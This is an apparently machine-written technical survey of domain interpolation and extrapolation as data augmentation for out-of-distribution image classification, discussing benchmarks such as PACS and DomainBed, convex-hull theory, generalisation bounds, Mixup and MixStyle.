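# Domain interpolation and domain extrapolation as data augmentation for out-of-distribution generalisation

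## Training domains, unseen domains and augmentation

Domain interpolation and domain extrapolation are two ways of making extra training data for a machine-learning model that will be used on a kind of data it has not seen. Interpolation blends the kinds of data already available, while extrapolation produces kinds that lie beyond them. Both belong to research on out-of-distribution generalisation, which aims to build models that still work when the data in use differ from the training data. Models often fail under these conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) gives the examples of self-driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light and weather, and medical systems that fail when moved to another hospital.

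The usual illustration is PACS, an image collection that Li, Yang and colleagues built for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017). It has four domains (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), each with the same seven classes: dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. A researcher trains a classifier on three domains and tests it on the fourth. According to the counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), a model tested on sketches trains on 6,062 photos, paintings and cartoons and is tested on 3,929 sketches. Most of the sketches have no colour, texture or background. Li and colleagues ran this test with AlexNet, an early image network pretrained on photos, and it classified 54% of the sketches correctly, compared with 88% of the photos when photos were the unseen domain.

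A domain is a probability distribution over inputs and labels for data that share one set of conditions, such as sketches or images from one hospital. A model is trained on source domains and tested on an unseen target domain. Domain generalisation means training the model to work on target domains without using any data from them, not even unlabelled data. In the single-source case, the model is trained on only one domain.

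The standard baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which ignores the boundaries between domains. It pools all $N$ source examples and picks the model $f$ with the lowest average loss $\ell$, a number that measures how wrong each prediction is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_e}\ell(f(x),y)$$

Here $D_e$ is the data from source domain $e$. For images, training nearly always starts from a backbone, a network pretrained on a larger dataset.

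Nothing in this formula mentions the target, so any hope of success rests on an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. One common assumption posits a meta-distribution $\mu$, a distribution from which the domains themselves are drawn. Li, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Finite Data*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

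which is the expected loss on a random example from a random domain. Under this assumption the three training parts of PACS are a sample of size three, however many images each one holds. More photos would not enlarge it. New domains might, and that is the case for making some.

Data augmentation means training on altered or generated examples alongside the real ones. The label must still be correct after the change. Mirroring a photo of a dog meets this requirement, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of augmentation as removing features, because a model trained on the same dog in many colours learns to disregard colour. This helps if the domains differ in colour, but nobody knows in advance how the target domain will differ. *PEER pressure* (2025), a paper on the single-source case, notes that matching a model's features on original and augmented images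 only guarantees features that are unaffected by the augmentation, and these may still vary with the domain.

### Hulls and spans

The words "between" and "beyond" need a definition. A weighted average of points $P_1,\dots,P_m$ multiplies each by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results, with weights that sum to one:

$$\sum_i w_i P_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The convex hull is everything obtainable this way with weights that are not negative:

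$$\mathrm{Conv}=\Big\{\sum_i w_iP_i:\ \sum_i w_i=1,\ w_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

The affine span drops the second condition, so some weights may be negative:

$$\mathrm{Aff}=\Big\{\sum_i w_iP_i:\ \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}$$

Suppose two numbers, brightness and contrast, describe a domain's style, with photos at (2, 1) and cartoons at (4, 3). Equal weights give (3, 2), which is halfway between them and inside the hull. Weights of −0.5 on photos and 1.5 on cartoons give (5, 4), which exaggerates how cartoons differ from photos. That point is outside the hull but still in the affine span, the straight line through photos and cartoons. A domain at (4, 1) differs from photos in a different direction than cartoons do, so it is off the line and no weights that sum to 1 can produce it.

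Domain interpolation creates training domains inside the convex hull of the existing ones, while domain extrapolation creates them outside it, either elsewhere in the affine span or in a new direction. Whether a method leaves the span matters because the span of a few domains is small. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) observes that mixing source domains allows at most one direction of variation per domain, whatever the dimension of the data. Three domains, for example, span at most a plane. A method that leaves the span has to get the new direction from another source, often a model trained on far more data.

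### Four spaces in which to blend

The formulas leave the points $P_i$ undefined. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) write in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* that "interpolation" and "extrapolation" have no "single agreed-upon meaning". At least four meanings are in use.

In theoretical work, the points are usually distributions. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) defines the hull as the set of all mixtures of the source domains. An equal mixture of photos and cartoons contains half photos and half cartoons. Each image could still have come from one of the sources, so mixing changes the proportions of the sources without producing a new kind of image.

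Averaging a photo and a cartoon pixel by pixel produces an image that looks like a double exposure. Inter-domain Mixup trains a model on such averages and blends the two labels in the same proportion. By construction, the averaged images lie inside the convex hull of the training images in pixel space, but their distribution lies outside the convex hull of the training distributions, because neither photos nor cartoons look like double exposures. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that averaging samples is very meaningful for data as complex as images.

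The pixel hull is also a poor test of novelty. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. For large $d$, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of $N$ earlier points only if $N$ exceeds about $2^{d/2}/d$. That is about eleven trillion points at 100 dimensions, and even a small image has thousands of dimensions. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, lies outside the hull of the training images. The same problem occurs with a network's internal features. When Balestriero and colleagues kept 10 randomly chosen features out of the 512 in a pretrained network, 90% of the test images of ImageNet, a large photo collection, fell inside the hull of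 the training set, but with 30 features only 1% did. Classifiers still handle such test images well, so lying outside this hull does not indicate a hard or unfamiliar domain.

A third version uses style statistics, the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel in the network, which carry much of an image's colour, contrast and texture. MixStyle (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, 2021) takes two training images $x$ and $y$ and a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. It keeps the content of $x$ but gives it the mean $\lambda\mu(x)+(1-\lambda)\mu(y)$ and the standard deviation $\lambda\sigma(x)+(1-\lambda)\sigma(y)$. The new statistics are inside the hull of the old ones, but the altered features as a whole may match neither domain, so in the space of distributions the same step can count as leaving the hull. *Test-Time Style Shifting* (2023) discusses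 MixStyle alongside DSU, which samples new statistics from a Gaussian distribution. Because a Gaussian is unbounded, some of those samples can fall outside even the hull of style statistics.

The fourth space is the latent space of a generator, a model that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. A good generator produces one coherent image from the midpoint of two codes, whereas averaging the pixels of two images superimposes one on the other. *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024), which studies generators that form an image by removing noise in steps, defines extrapolation as generating examples whose latent variables lie outside the hull of those behind the training data. It leaves extrapolation far from the training domain to future work. *Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization*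 (2022) makes the same distinction for the codes inside a classifier, where a blend with any negative weight is an extrapolation.

Calling a method "interpolation" therefore conveys little unless the space is named. It also matters whether the points are whole domains or single images. PACS, for example, has three domains for training but thousands of images.

### The benchmarks and the plain baseline

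Four image collections recur in the experiments. The sizes and accuracies below come from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who fine-tuned ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, with plain ERM.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Average ERM accuracy | Easiest and hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 85.7% | photos 97.8%, cartoons 78.0% |
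| VLCS | four photo collections: Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007 | 5 | 10,729 | 77.4% | Caltech101 97.6%, LabelMe 63.3% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 65 | 15,588 | 67.5% | real 77.3%, clipart 53.4% |
| DomainNet | clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, real, sketch | 345 | 586,575 | 41.2% | real 60.6%, quickdraw 12.8% |

How the domains differ depends on the dataset. In VLCS they are all photographs, and the shift comes from how each collection was put together. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes OfficeHome's "product" images as showing objects without a background and its "real" images as taken with an ordinary camera. Li, Yang and colleagues built PACS because they found photo-only benchmarks too easy. Testing on an unseen domain instead of the training domain reduced accuracy by 20.2% on PACS, compared with 10.0% on VLCS. They also argued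 that sketches, unlike photos, are scarce, although sketches are the largest of the four domains in PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz are less convinced that the task is realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect and label a few.

In the leave-one-out protocol, researchers train on all domains but one, test on the held-out domain, repeat this for every domain and average the results. If they choose settings such as the learning rate by checking accuracy on the held-out domain, they use data that is supposed to be unavailable. They can avoid this by setting aside part of each training domain and choosing the settings that perform best there.

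Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that researchers often published comparisons without describing this choice. They built a common test bed, DomainBed, with seven datasets (the four above, two made from handwritten digits and one of wildlife photos), and ran nine algorithms through it. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm on each target domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Carefully tuned ERM averaged 67.0%, inter-domain Mixup 67.1%, and CORAL, which makes the statistics of features match across domains, 67.2%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. Mixup gained 1.5 points on OfficeHome and lost 1.6 on DomainNet. On the photo and art datasets, the ERM baseline already used random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey, so the comparison measured what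 each method adds to ordinary augmentation.

That result dates from the start of the decade, but a better-tuned baseline, *ERM++* (2023), again beat the methods of its day. More recent results depend on the backbone. With ResNet-50, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 59.8% for ERM over four datasets, 54.4% for MixStyle and 61.9% for SAGM, a stronger method. With CLIP, a backbone pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) reports 65.5% for ERM and 78.1% for the best single method, and much of that gap is due to pretraining. The older finding largely holds outside still images, both in phone-based activity recognition (*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, 2026) and in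 a benchmark that combines video, sound and other signals (*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), although one method in that benchmark beat ERM by eight points at diagnosing motor faults.

### The dispute over blending

Li, Ren and colleagues argue that earlier augmentation mostly stays inside the hull of the existing domains, so the small number of sources remains the bottleneck. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) similarly argues that, with a single source, augmentation fails to cover styles far from that source. Both papers use image generators to address these problems.

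The case for blending is that it is easy, safe and often sufficient. Zhou and colleagues describe MixStyle as synthesising novel domains and as "extremely easy to implement". It needs no generator, and it usually preserves each image's label because it leaves the content unchanged. *Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) goes further and assumes that the unseen domain's distribution over learned features lies inside the hull of the source distributions. It argues that no guarantee is possible without this assumption, but that is hardly evidence that sketches, for example, lie between photos, paintings and cartoons.

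Recent results modestly support blending domains. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) averages domains by moving probability mass partway from one to another, which creates intermediate examples, whereas a mixture would only pool the existing ones. On OfficeHome, this method beat empirical risk minimisation (ERM) by more than the variation between random seeds, while Domain MixUp, a simpler method, did not. On DomainNet, Domain MixUp had the largest gain, 1.06 points.

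MixStyle produces styles that no source domain has but that lie between the styles of two source domains, such as one halfway between photo and cartoon. The disagreement over whether these styles are new is partly about the definition of "new". Experiments can settle whether a given target domain differs from the sources along directions in which the sources already differ from each other.

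## What mixtures of the training domains can reach

The simplest way to blend domains is to pick one of the $K$ source domains at random, choosing domain $i$ with probability $w_i$, and then draw an example from it. The resulting distribution is a mixture of the source distributions, and the set of all such mixtures is their convex hull. Real target domains are sometimes mixtures of this kind. If three hospitals each use a different scanner, a fourth hospital that owns one of each and sees similar patients will produce a mixture of their images.

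ERM trains on one such mixture, in which each domain's weight is its share of the pooled examples. When sketches are the target in PACS, the sources are 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings and 2,344 cartoons, so the weights are about 0.28, 0.34 and 0.39. Other weights would change the trained model, which might help if the target resembles one source more than the others. But whatever the weights, every training image still comes from one of the sources.

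### The worst mixture is one of the sources

Let $R_i(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ on source domain $i$. An expected loss is an average over examples, so the loss on a mixture is the average of the source losses with the same weights:

$$R_w(f)=\sum_i w_iR_i(f)\le\max_i R_i(f)$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.1 on photos, 0.2 on paintings and 0.6 on cartoons. Its loss on an equal mixture is 0.3. Moving weight towards cartoons raises the loss, up to 0.6 when the mixture is all cartoons. No mixture gives a higher loss, since an average cannot exceed its largest term. Geometrically, the possible weights form a triangle, and the loss is linear in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner.

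This holds for every model, so it also holds for the model with the lowest worst-case loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues state the result as an equality:

$$\min_f\ \max_{P\in\mathrm{Conv}}R_P(f)=\min_f\ \max_{i}R_i(f)$$

The left side covers infinitely many mixtures and the right side covers only $K$ source domains, but they are the same problem. Anyone who expects the target to be a mixture can therefore train for the worst source instead of generating mixtures. However, this does not protect against targets that are not mixtures of the sources.

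The usual name for this kind of training is group distributionally robust optimisation. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment by Sagawa and others in which it did no better than strongly regularised ERM, once the networks were large enough to fit the training data perfectly. They also wanted a setting in which the number and variety of domains would matter, so they analysed a repeated game. In each round a learner picks a model, an opponent picks a mixture, and the learner updates. They measure regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, which deep networks do not have, they prove that no algorithm improves on ERM's worst-case regret without further assumptions. (Allowing negative weights makes the problem computationally hard.)

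### A bound based on distance from the hull

Most targets are not exact mixtures, so a useful guarantee has to allow for some distance between the target and the hull. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* proves one. For a target domain $T$ and losses between 0 and 1,

$$R_T(f)\le\sum_i w_iR_i(f)+\gamma+\varepsilon+\text{label mismatch}$$

The weights $w_i$ belong to the mixture nearest to the target. The first term is the model's loss on that mixture, and the other three are penalties:

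- $\gamma$ is the distance from the target to its nearest mixture, so it is zero if the target lies in the hull.
- $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between any two sources.
- Label mismatch is how often the correct label for an input differs between the target and the nearest mixture. It is zero if one labelling rule holds in every domain.

Distance here depends on a class of yes-or-no classifiers. One finds the classifier whose rate of positive outputs differs most between two domains, and doubles that difference. The result is 0 if no classifier in the class can tell the domains apart and 2 if one of them separates the domains perfectly. (The theorem uses slightly different classes for $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$.)

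Adding a mixture to the training set changes neither distance. The hull already contained the mixture, so the hull and the target's distance from it stay the same. A classifier's positive rate on a mixture is an average of its rates on the sources, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. Two mixtures therefore cannot be further apart than the two most distant sources, which leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. The paper recommends collecting diverse data because the hull of more varied sources is more likely to contain the target, but mixtures of existing sources do not provide that diversity.

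The bound can be too loose to be informative. A loss never exceeds 1, so if some classifier in the class separates the target perfectly from every mixture, then $\gamma=2$ and the bound holds for any model. This may well happen when the target is sketches, which are easy to tell apart from photos, paintings and cartoons. Estimating $\gamma$ also requires data from the target. The training data can be used to reduce $\varepsilon$, and the paper's method does this by training an encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, to make the sources hard to distinguish.

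*Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which that strategy fails. The two sources are round clouds of points, one centred at $x_1=-3$ and the other at $x_1=3$. Class 1 is the right half of the left cloud and the left half of the right cloud, so the rule "class 1 if $x_1$ is between −3 and 3" is almost perfect on both. An encoder that shifts both clouds to the same centre brings $\varepsilon$ to zero, but points that land in the same place then have opposite labels depending on which cloud they came from. Any classifier applied to the encoder's output therefore has error rates on the two sources that add up to 1.

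Unequal class frequencies cause a related problem. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, describe one hospital with mostly pneumonia cases and another with mostly enlarged hearts. Matching the overall features of the two hospitals may match pneumonia with enlarged hearts. Their bound adds terms for labels that differ between domains and for examples close to the decision boundary, but it still starts from the mixture nearest to the target.

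### Why blends do not count as extra domains

Other bounds do improve as the number of domains grows, which might seem to favour blending. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, consider $K$ source domains with $m$ examples each and prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$R_\mu(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\mathcal R_{mK}+2\mathcal R_{K}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mK}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

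Here $R_\mu(f)$ is the expected loss on a new domain from the meta-distribution $\mu$, and $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss. The two $\mathcal R$ terms measure how easily the class of models could fit random labels. More images per domain shrink the fourth term but do not affect the last, which depends only on the number of domains.

For three domains and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 2.35, which is too large to be useful for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains. If blends counted as domains, one could generate 10,000 of them from the same three sources and reduce the term to 0.04 without collecting any new images.

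They do not count because the proof assumes that the domains are independent draws from $\mu$. Independent draws are informative because their peculiarities tend to cancel out in the average. Suppose that a fixed model's loss varies from one random domain to the next with variance $\sigma^2$. The average over $K$ independent domains then has variance $\sigma^2/K$. For mixtures, the average over any number of them is still a weighted sum of the same $K$ source losses. With average weights $\bar w_i$, its variance is

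$$\sigma^2\sum_i\bar w_i^2\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Ten thousand mixtures of three domains are therefore no more informative about the meta-distribution than the three domains themselves.

Li, Ren and colleagues get around the small number of sources by sampling from a substitute meta-distribution $\mu'$ that can supply any number of domains. This adds a term to the bound, equal to the largest gap over all models between the expected loss under $\mu'$ and under $\mu$. One could try this with mixtures by letting $\mu'$ draw random weights for three fixed sources. The expected loss under $\mu'$ would then be a weighted average of the three source losses, and the extra term would measure how far that average can be from the expected loss under $\mu$, which is the same uncertainty the extra domains were meant to remove. Li, Ren and colleagues use a language model as the substitute, which can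 bring in outside knowledge, but they assume without proof that the gap is small.

Newer theory still assumes that domains are drawn independently. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, ask how many domains a learner must see before its error is below a threshold $\tau$ on nearly all new ones. The answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, which is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every subset, some model has an error clearly below $\tau$ on the subset and above $\tau$ on the rest. No such set can contain two domains along with their mixture, because a model with a low error on both also has a low error on the mixture. Their algorithm minimises the worst error over the observed domains, so by the corner argument adding mixtures would not change its objective. *Rural Readiness* (2026) reduces the number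 of domains required, and its guarantee for new domains also relies on independent draws.

The spread of the training domains matters as well as their number. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) reports that a few training domains can be enough if the shift among them is large enough. Mixing does not help here either, because no two mixtures are further apart than the two most distant training domains.

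One experiment seems to contradict this, but its error measure can improve even when the model gets worse. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove another bound that improves with the number of independently drawn domains. They test it with one, two and three source domains, and with six made by blending the style statistics of pairs of sources with MixStyle. On PACS, OfficeHome and a set of digit collections, more domains usually meant a lower "domain generalization error", which they define as the error on the target minus the average error on the training data. If blending raised the training error from 1% to 6% and the target error from 25% to 26%, this measure would fall from 24 to 20 points. The experiment therefore does not show that the six blended domains are equivalent to six independent ones,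 though blending style statistics may still help because it creates features that no source has.

### A worked example in three dimensions

A small example shows what happens when blending does create new styles. Suppose three numbers describe a domain's style: colour, contrast and line thickness, each measured relative to domain A. The three sources and the target are

$$A=(0,0,0),\quad B=(1,0,0),\quad C=(0,1,0),\quad T=(0.5,\,0.5,\,2)$$

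A blend now averages positions in style space, so the midpoint of A and B is a style that neither of them has. With weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the blend is $(b,c,0)$. Its squared distance from the target is

$$(b-0.5)^2+(c-0.5)^2+2^2$$

The best choice is $b=c=0.5$ and $a=0$, which gives the blend $(0.5,0.5,0)$ at a distance of 2. A million blends would fill the triangle between the sources more densely than ten, but the nearest would still be 2 away, because the sources all have the same line thickness and so do their blends.

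Negative weights do not solve this problem. Reversing the mix gives $2A-0.5B-0.5C=(-0.5,-0.5,0)$, which is outside the triangle but still in its plane. Here, that point is about 2.45 from the target, further than the best blend.

The gap matters because the model can't learn from the training data how to weight line thickness. Suppose a linear model's score includes $u_3$ times line thickness. Plain gradient descent updates $u_3$ in proportion to the line thickness of the training examples, which is always zero. If $u_3$ starts at 0.4, it stays there however long training lasts and however many blends it includes. On the target, this term shifts the score by 0.8. The error comes from the initial value of $u_3$ and can't be detected on the training data, where the term is always zero.

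Adding a fourth source with thicker lines, $D=(0,0,1)$, makes D itself the nearest blend to the target, at a distance of about 1.22, and $u_3$ now affects the training loss. The target is still outside the hull, but it is now in the affine span, because $-2A+0.5B+0.5C+2D=(0.5,0.5,2)$. Adding any number of blends of A, B and C could not have done this, because they contain no new direction.

The same reasoning works for any number of domains. Since the weights sum to one, any weighted combination equals the first source plus multiples of differences from it:

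$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iP_i=P_1+\sum_{i=2}^{K}w_i(P_i-P_1)$$

The right-hand side has only $K-1$ differences, so $K$ domains span at most $K-1$ dimensions. The five sources in a DomainNet test, for example, span at most four dimensions, but a network layer with 64 channels has 128 style statistics. If the target's difference from a source were equally likely to point in any direction in that 128-dimensional space, the plane spanned by three sources would capture on average 2/128, or 1.6%, of its squared length.

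### Hulls of single images

The 6,062 training images in the PACS sketch test can vary in all 128 style statistics, even though the average styles of their three domains lie in one plane. The hull of the individual images can therefore have all 128 dimensions, and a new image could fall inside it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are fewer images than dimensions.

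However, having more points than dimensions is not nearly enough. In 1988, Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed that with up to roughly $2^{d/2}$ random points in a $d$-dimensional ball, it is very likely that none lies inside the hull of the others. Balestriero and colleagues cite this as the threshold at which one new point will probably fall inside the hull, but that takes far more points, because a set of $N$ points has $N$ chances for one to be inside and a new point has only one. Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, give the threshold for a single new point as about $d^{d/2}$, which at 100 dimensions is around $10^{100}$ points. For points from a Gaussian distribution it is about $e^{d/2}$, or $5\times10^{21}$. Both figures are far larger than the eleven trillion that follow from the formula in Balestriero and colleagues,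 so the correction strengthens their case.

This is because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, an inner ball with 95% of the radius contains only 0.6% of the volume, so nearly every new point lands in the outer shell, where the hull has large gaps. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* concludes from this that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

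Measurements on real images follow the same pattern. Balestriero and colleagues took random linear projections of ImageNet, with about a million training images, and checked how many test images fell inside the training hull. The share was 81% with 10 dimensions, 48% with 20 and 22% with 30. The Gaussian formula is meant for large $d$, but for these dimensions it gives thresholds of about 150, 22,000 and 3.3 million points.

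They also tested whether fewer points are needed when the data have few underlying factors. They generated points along a bent path, so a single number determined each point, but the path turned into a new dimension at every corner. The number of points required still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the path passed through. When they kept Gaussian data within a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding dimensions around it did not change the number required. That number depends on the dimension of the affine span, which also limits mixtures of domains.

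### Is the hull a useful guide?

One objection to using hulls at all is that classifiers do well on test images outside the training hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that interpolation and extrapolation, as defined by hulls, are poor indicators of how well a model generalises.

The objection is sound for whether a point lies inside the hull, but weaker for how far outside it lies and in which direction. If the line thickness of the training images in the worked example varied slightly, between −0.1 and 0.1, a new photo at 0.12 would be outside the hull by only 0.02, in a direction in which the training images vary. The target at 2 would be outside by 1.9. Both are "extrapolation", but only the second requires the model to handle a line thickness far from any in training. The bound based on $\gamma$ uses a distance for this reason, so it does not require the target to be strictly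 inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, challenges the measurements, arguing that a network's features may look high-dimensional while following a curved surface of few dimensions. For example, on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the point at 45° is halfway between the ends by angle, but its coordinates are about (0.71, 0.71), which is off the straight line between the ends and so outside their convex hull.

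To find the underlying dimensions, he trained small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, then compressed their last 128 features with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes data through a narrow layer and reconstructs it. Eight dimensions, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the original accuracy, and better classifiers needed fewer. Most test images were inside the training hull in this compressed space. Even there, accuracy was clearly related to how close an image was to training examples, but had no obvious relationship with whether it was inside the hull.

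Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make data look like interpolation when it is not. They used eight popular methods to reduce high-dimensional cubes to two dimensions, and the results did not preserve the fact that no corner of a cube lies inside the convex hull of the others. The preserved accuracy in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment is a reasonable answer to this warning, since it shows that the compressed space retains what the classifier uses. But his training and test images came from the same datasets, so the result provides little evidence about an unseen domain.

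There is more hope for domains if real shifts involve only a few factors. If hospitals differed only in the brightness and contrast of their scans, three suitably different hospitals would span all the variation. Some methods make a similar assumption. Wang and colleagues describe work on medical images by Haoliang Li and others (2020) that treats each domain's features as a linear combination of those of the other domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* takes the opposite view, that domains can differ in a great many attributes.

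Mixtures of the training domains can fail to reach the target even when the domains differ in only one factor. Suppose the sources are digits rotated by 0° and 60°, and the target is digits rotated by 30°. The target angle is halfway between the source angles, but a mixture of the sources contains only digits at 0° and 60°. Reaching the target requires an operation that changes the angle.

An encoder could also bring the target closer by discarding the features that set it apart. In the worked example, an encoder that ignores line thickness would map the target to (0.5, 0.5), on the edge of the triangle between the sources, and the distance would drop from 2 to zero. But line thickness never varies in the three sources, so their data give no reason to prefer an encoder that ignores it. That preference has to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining on images with lines of many widths or augmentation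 that changes line thickness.

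## Blending images and styles from different domains

Blending methods can average pixels, style statistics, Fourier amplitudes or quantities inside an image generator. This choice determines whether the result looks like something between two domains. For example, averaging the pixels of a digit at 0° and a digit at 60° produces two faint overlapping digits rather than one digit at 30°.

### Pixels and labels

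Mixup starts from two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, whose labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ are lists of class probabilities. It draws a random weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and trains the network on

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

In the cross-domain form, the two images come from different domains. If a photo of a dog has a weight of 0.7 and a cartoon horse has 0.3, the blended image's label is 70% dog and 30% horse.

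A blend of two training images has new pixel values but is not a new kind of image. Any weighted sum of pixels, such as overall brightness, has a value in the blend that lies between its values in the two originals. If that value is the same in every source image, it is the same in every blend. Contrast is not a weighted sum and can fall outside the range of the sources. An equal blend of two unrelated images with the same contrast has only about 71% of that contrast ($1/\sqrt2$), because bright areas of one often fall on dark areas of the other. This loss of contrast makes the blend look more like a washed-out double exposure than a new kind of image such as a sketch.

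In DomainBed, mixup's average accuracy was almost the same as ERM's. When Zhou and colleagues tested mixup on PACS with ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 78.5%.

Mixup did much worse on coloured digits in Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Classifiers via Generative Interpolation*, scoring 46.8% against 55.9% for ERM. In that test, a digit's colour is a clue to its label during training but is unreliable at test time. One likely reason for the low score is that mixup preserves the misleading clue. If most 3s are red and most 7s are green, blending the colours 70/30 also blends the labels 70/30, so colour still predicts the label.

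### When a blend lands on another class

An equal blend of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, which conflicts with the labels of the real 8s in the training set. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) calls this manifold intrusion, where the manifold is the set of all valid images.

They prove that the conflict is unavoidable whenever a blend is itself a valid image. Let $G(x)$ be the correct label of $x$, written as a list of probabilities. Mixup trains the network to satisfy

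$$G(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j)=\lambda G(x_i)+(1-\lambda)G(x_j)$$

If the blend is a valid image, the left side puts all the probability on one class, but the right side splits it between two classes when $x_i$ and $x_j$ have different labels. No function can satisfy both, so the network has to fit either the real images or the blends less well. Blends that are not valid images have no correct label to contradict. For those, Guo and colleagues regard mixup as a useful constraint that makes the network's output change linearly between training examples.

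In one study, mixup with a badly chosen distribution of weights reduced accuracy on a small version of CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes. The study's solution is an extra network that learns which weights avoid collisions between blended images and real images of other classes. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) instead favours blends of examples that are close together. This is awkward for domain generalisation, because cross-domain blending needs pairs of images from different domains, which are often far apart.

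Another option is to blend only images of the same class. Palakkadavath, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization with Interpolation Robustness*, take two such images from different domains, encode them as $z$ and $z'$, and train the classifier to give the same label along the whole path between them:

$$\hat z=z+w\,(z'-z),\qquad 0\le w\le 1$$

A second version uses a small network to bend the path, in case the intermediate domains do not lie on a straight line. Blending the codes of a 3 at 15° and a 3 at 30° produced images of a single 3 at angles in between, whereas pixel blending superimposed the two. This kind of blending could reach the 30° target from sources at 0° and 60°, although a 60° gap is harder to bridge than a 15° one. Blending within a class also avoids split labels, but the result can still look like a different class. Even in pixel space, a small 0 blended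 with another 0 just below it looks like an 8.

### Style statistics

MixStyle blends the style statistics of two images $x$ and $y$ from the same batch (the group of images that the network processes together), with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. In the network's early layers, it normalises each channel of $x$ and then applies the blended standard deviation $\gamma$ and mean $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{MixStyle}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

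Suppose one channel of $x$ has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. The same channel of $y$ has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. With $\lambda=0.75$, the blended mean is $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$ and the blended standard deviation is $0.75\times1+0.25\times3=1.5$. Normalising $x$ gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, and multiplying these by 1.5 and adding 3 gives 1.5, 1.5, 4.5 and 4.5. The low and high values stay in the same positions, so the label should still apply. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the blended mean lies between 2 and 6.

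Zhou and colleagues draw the mixing weight $\lambda$ from a Beta(0.1, 0.1) distribution, which puts about 81% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. An image therefore usually keeps nearly all of its own style or takes on nearly all of the other image's style. They blend styles in about half of the training passes and never at test time.

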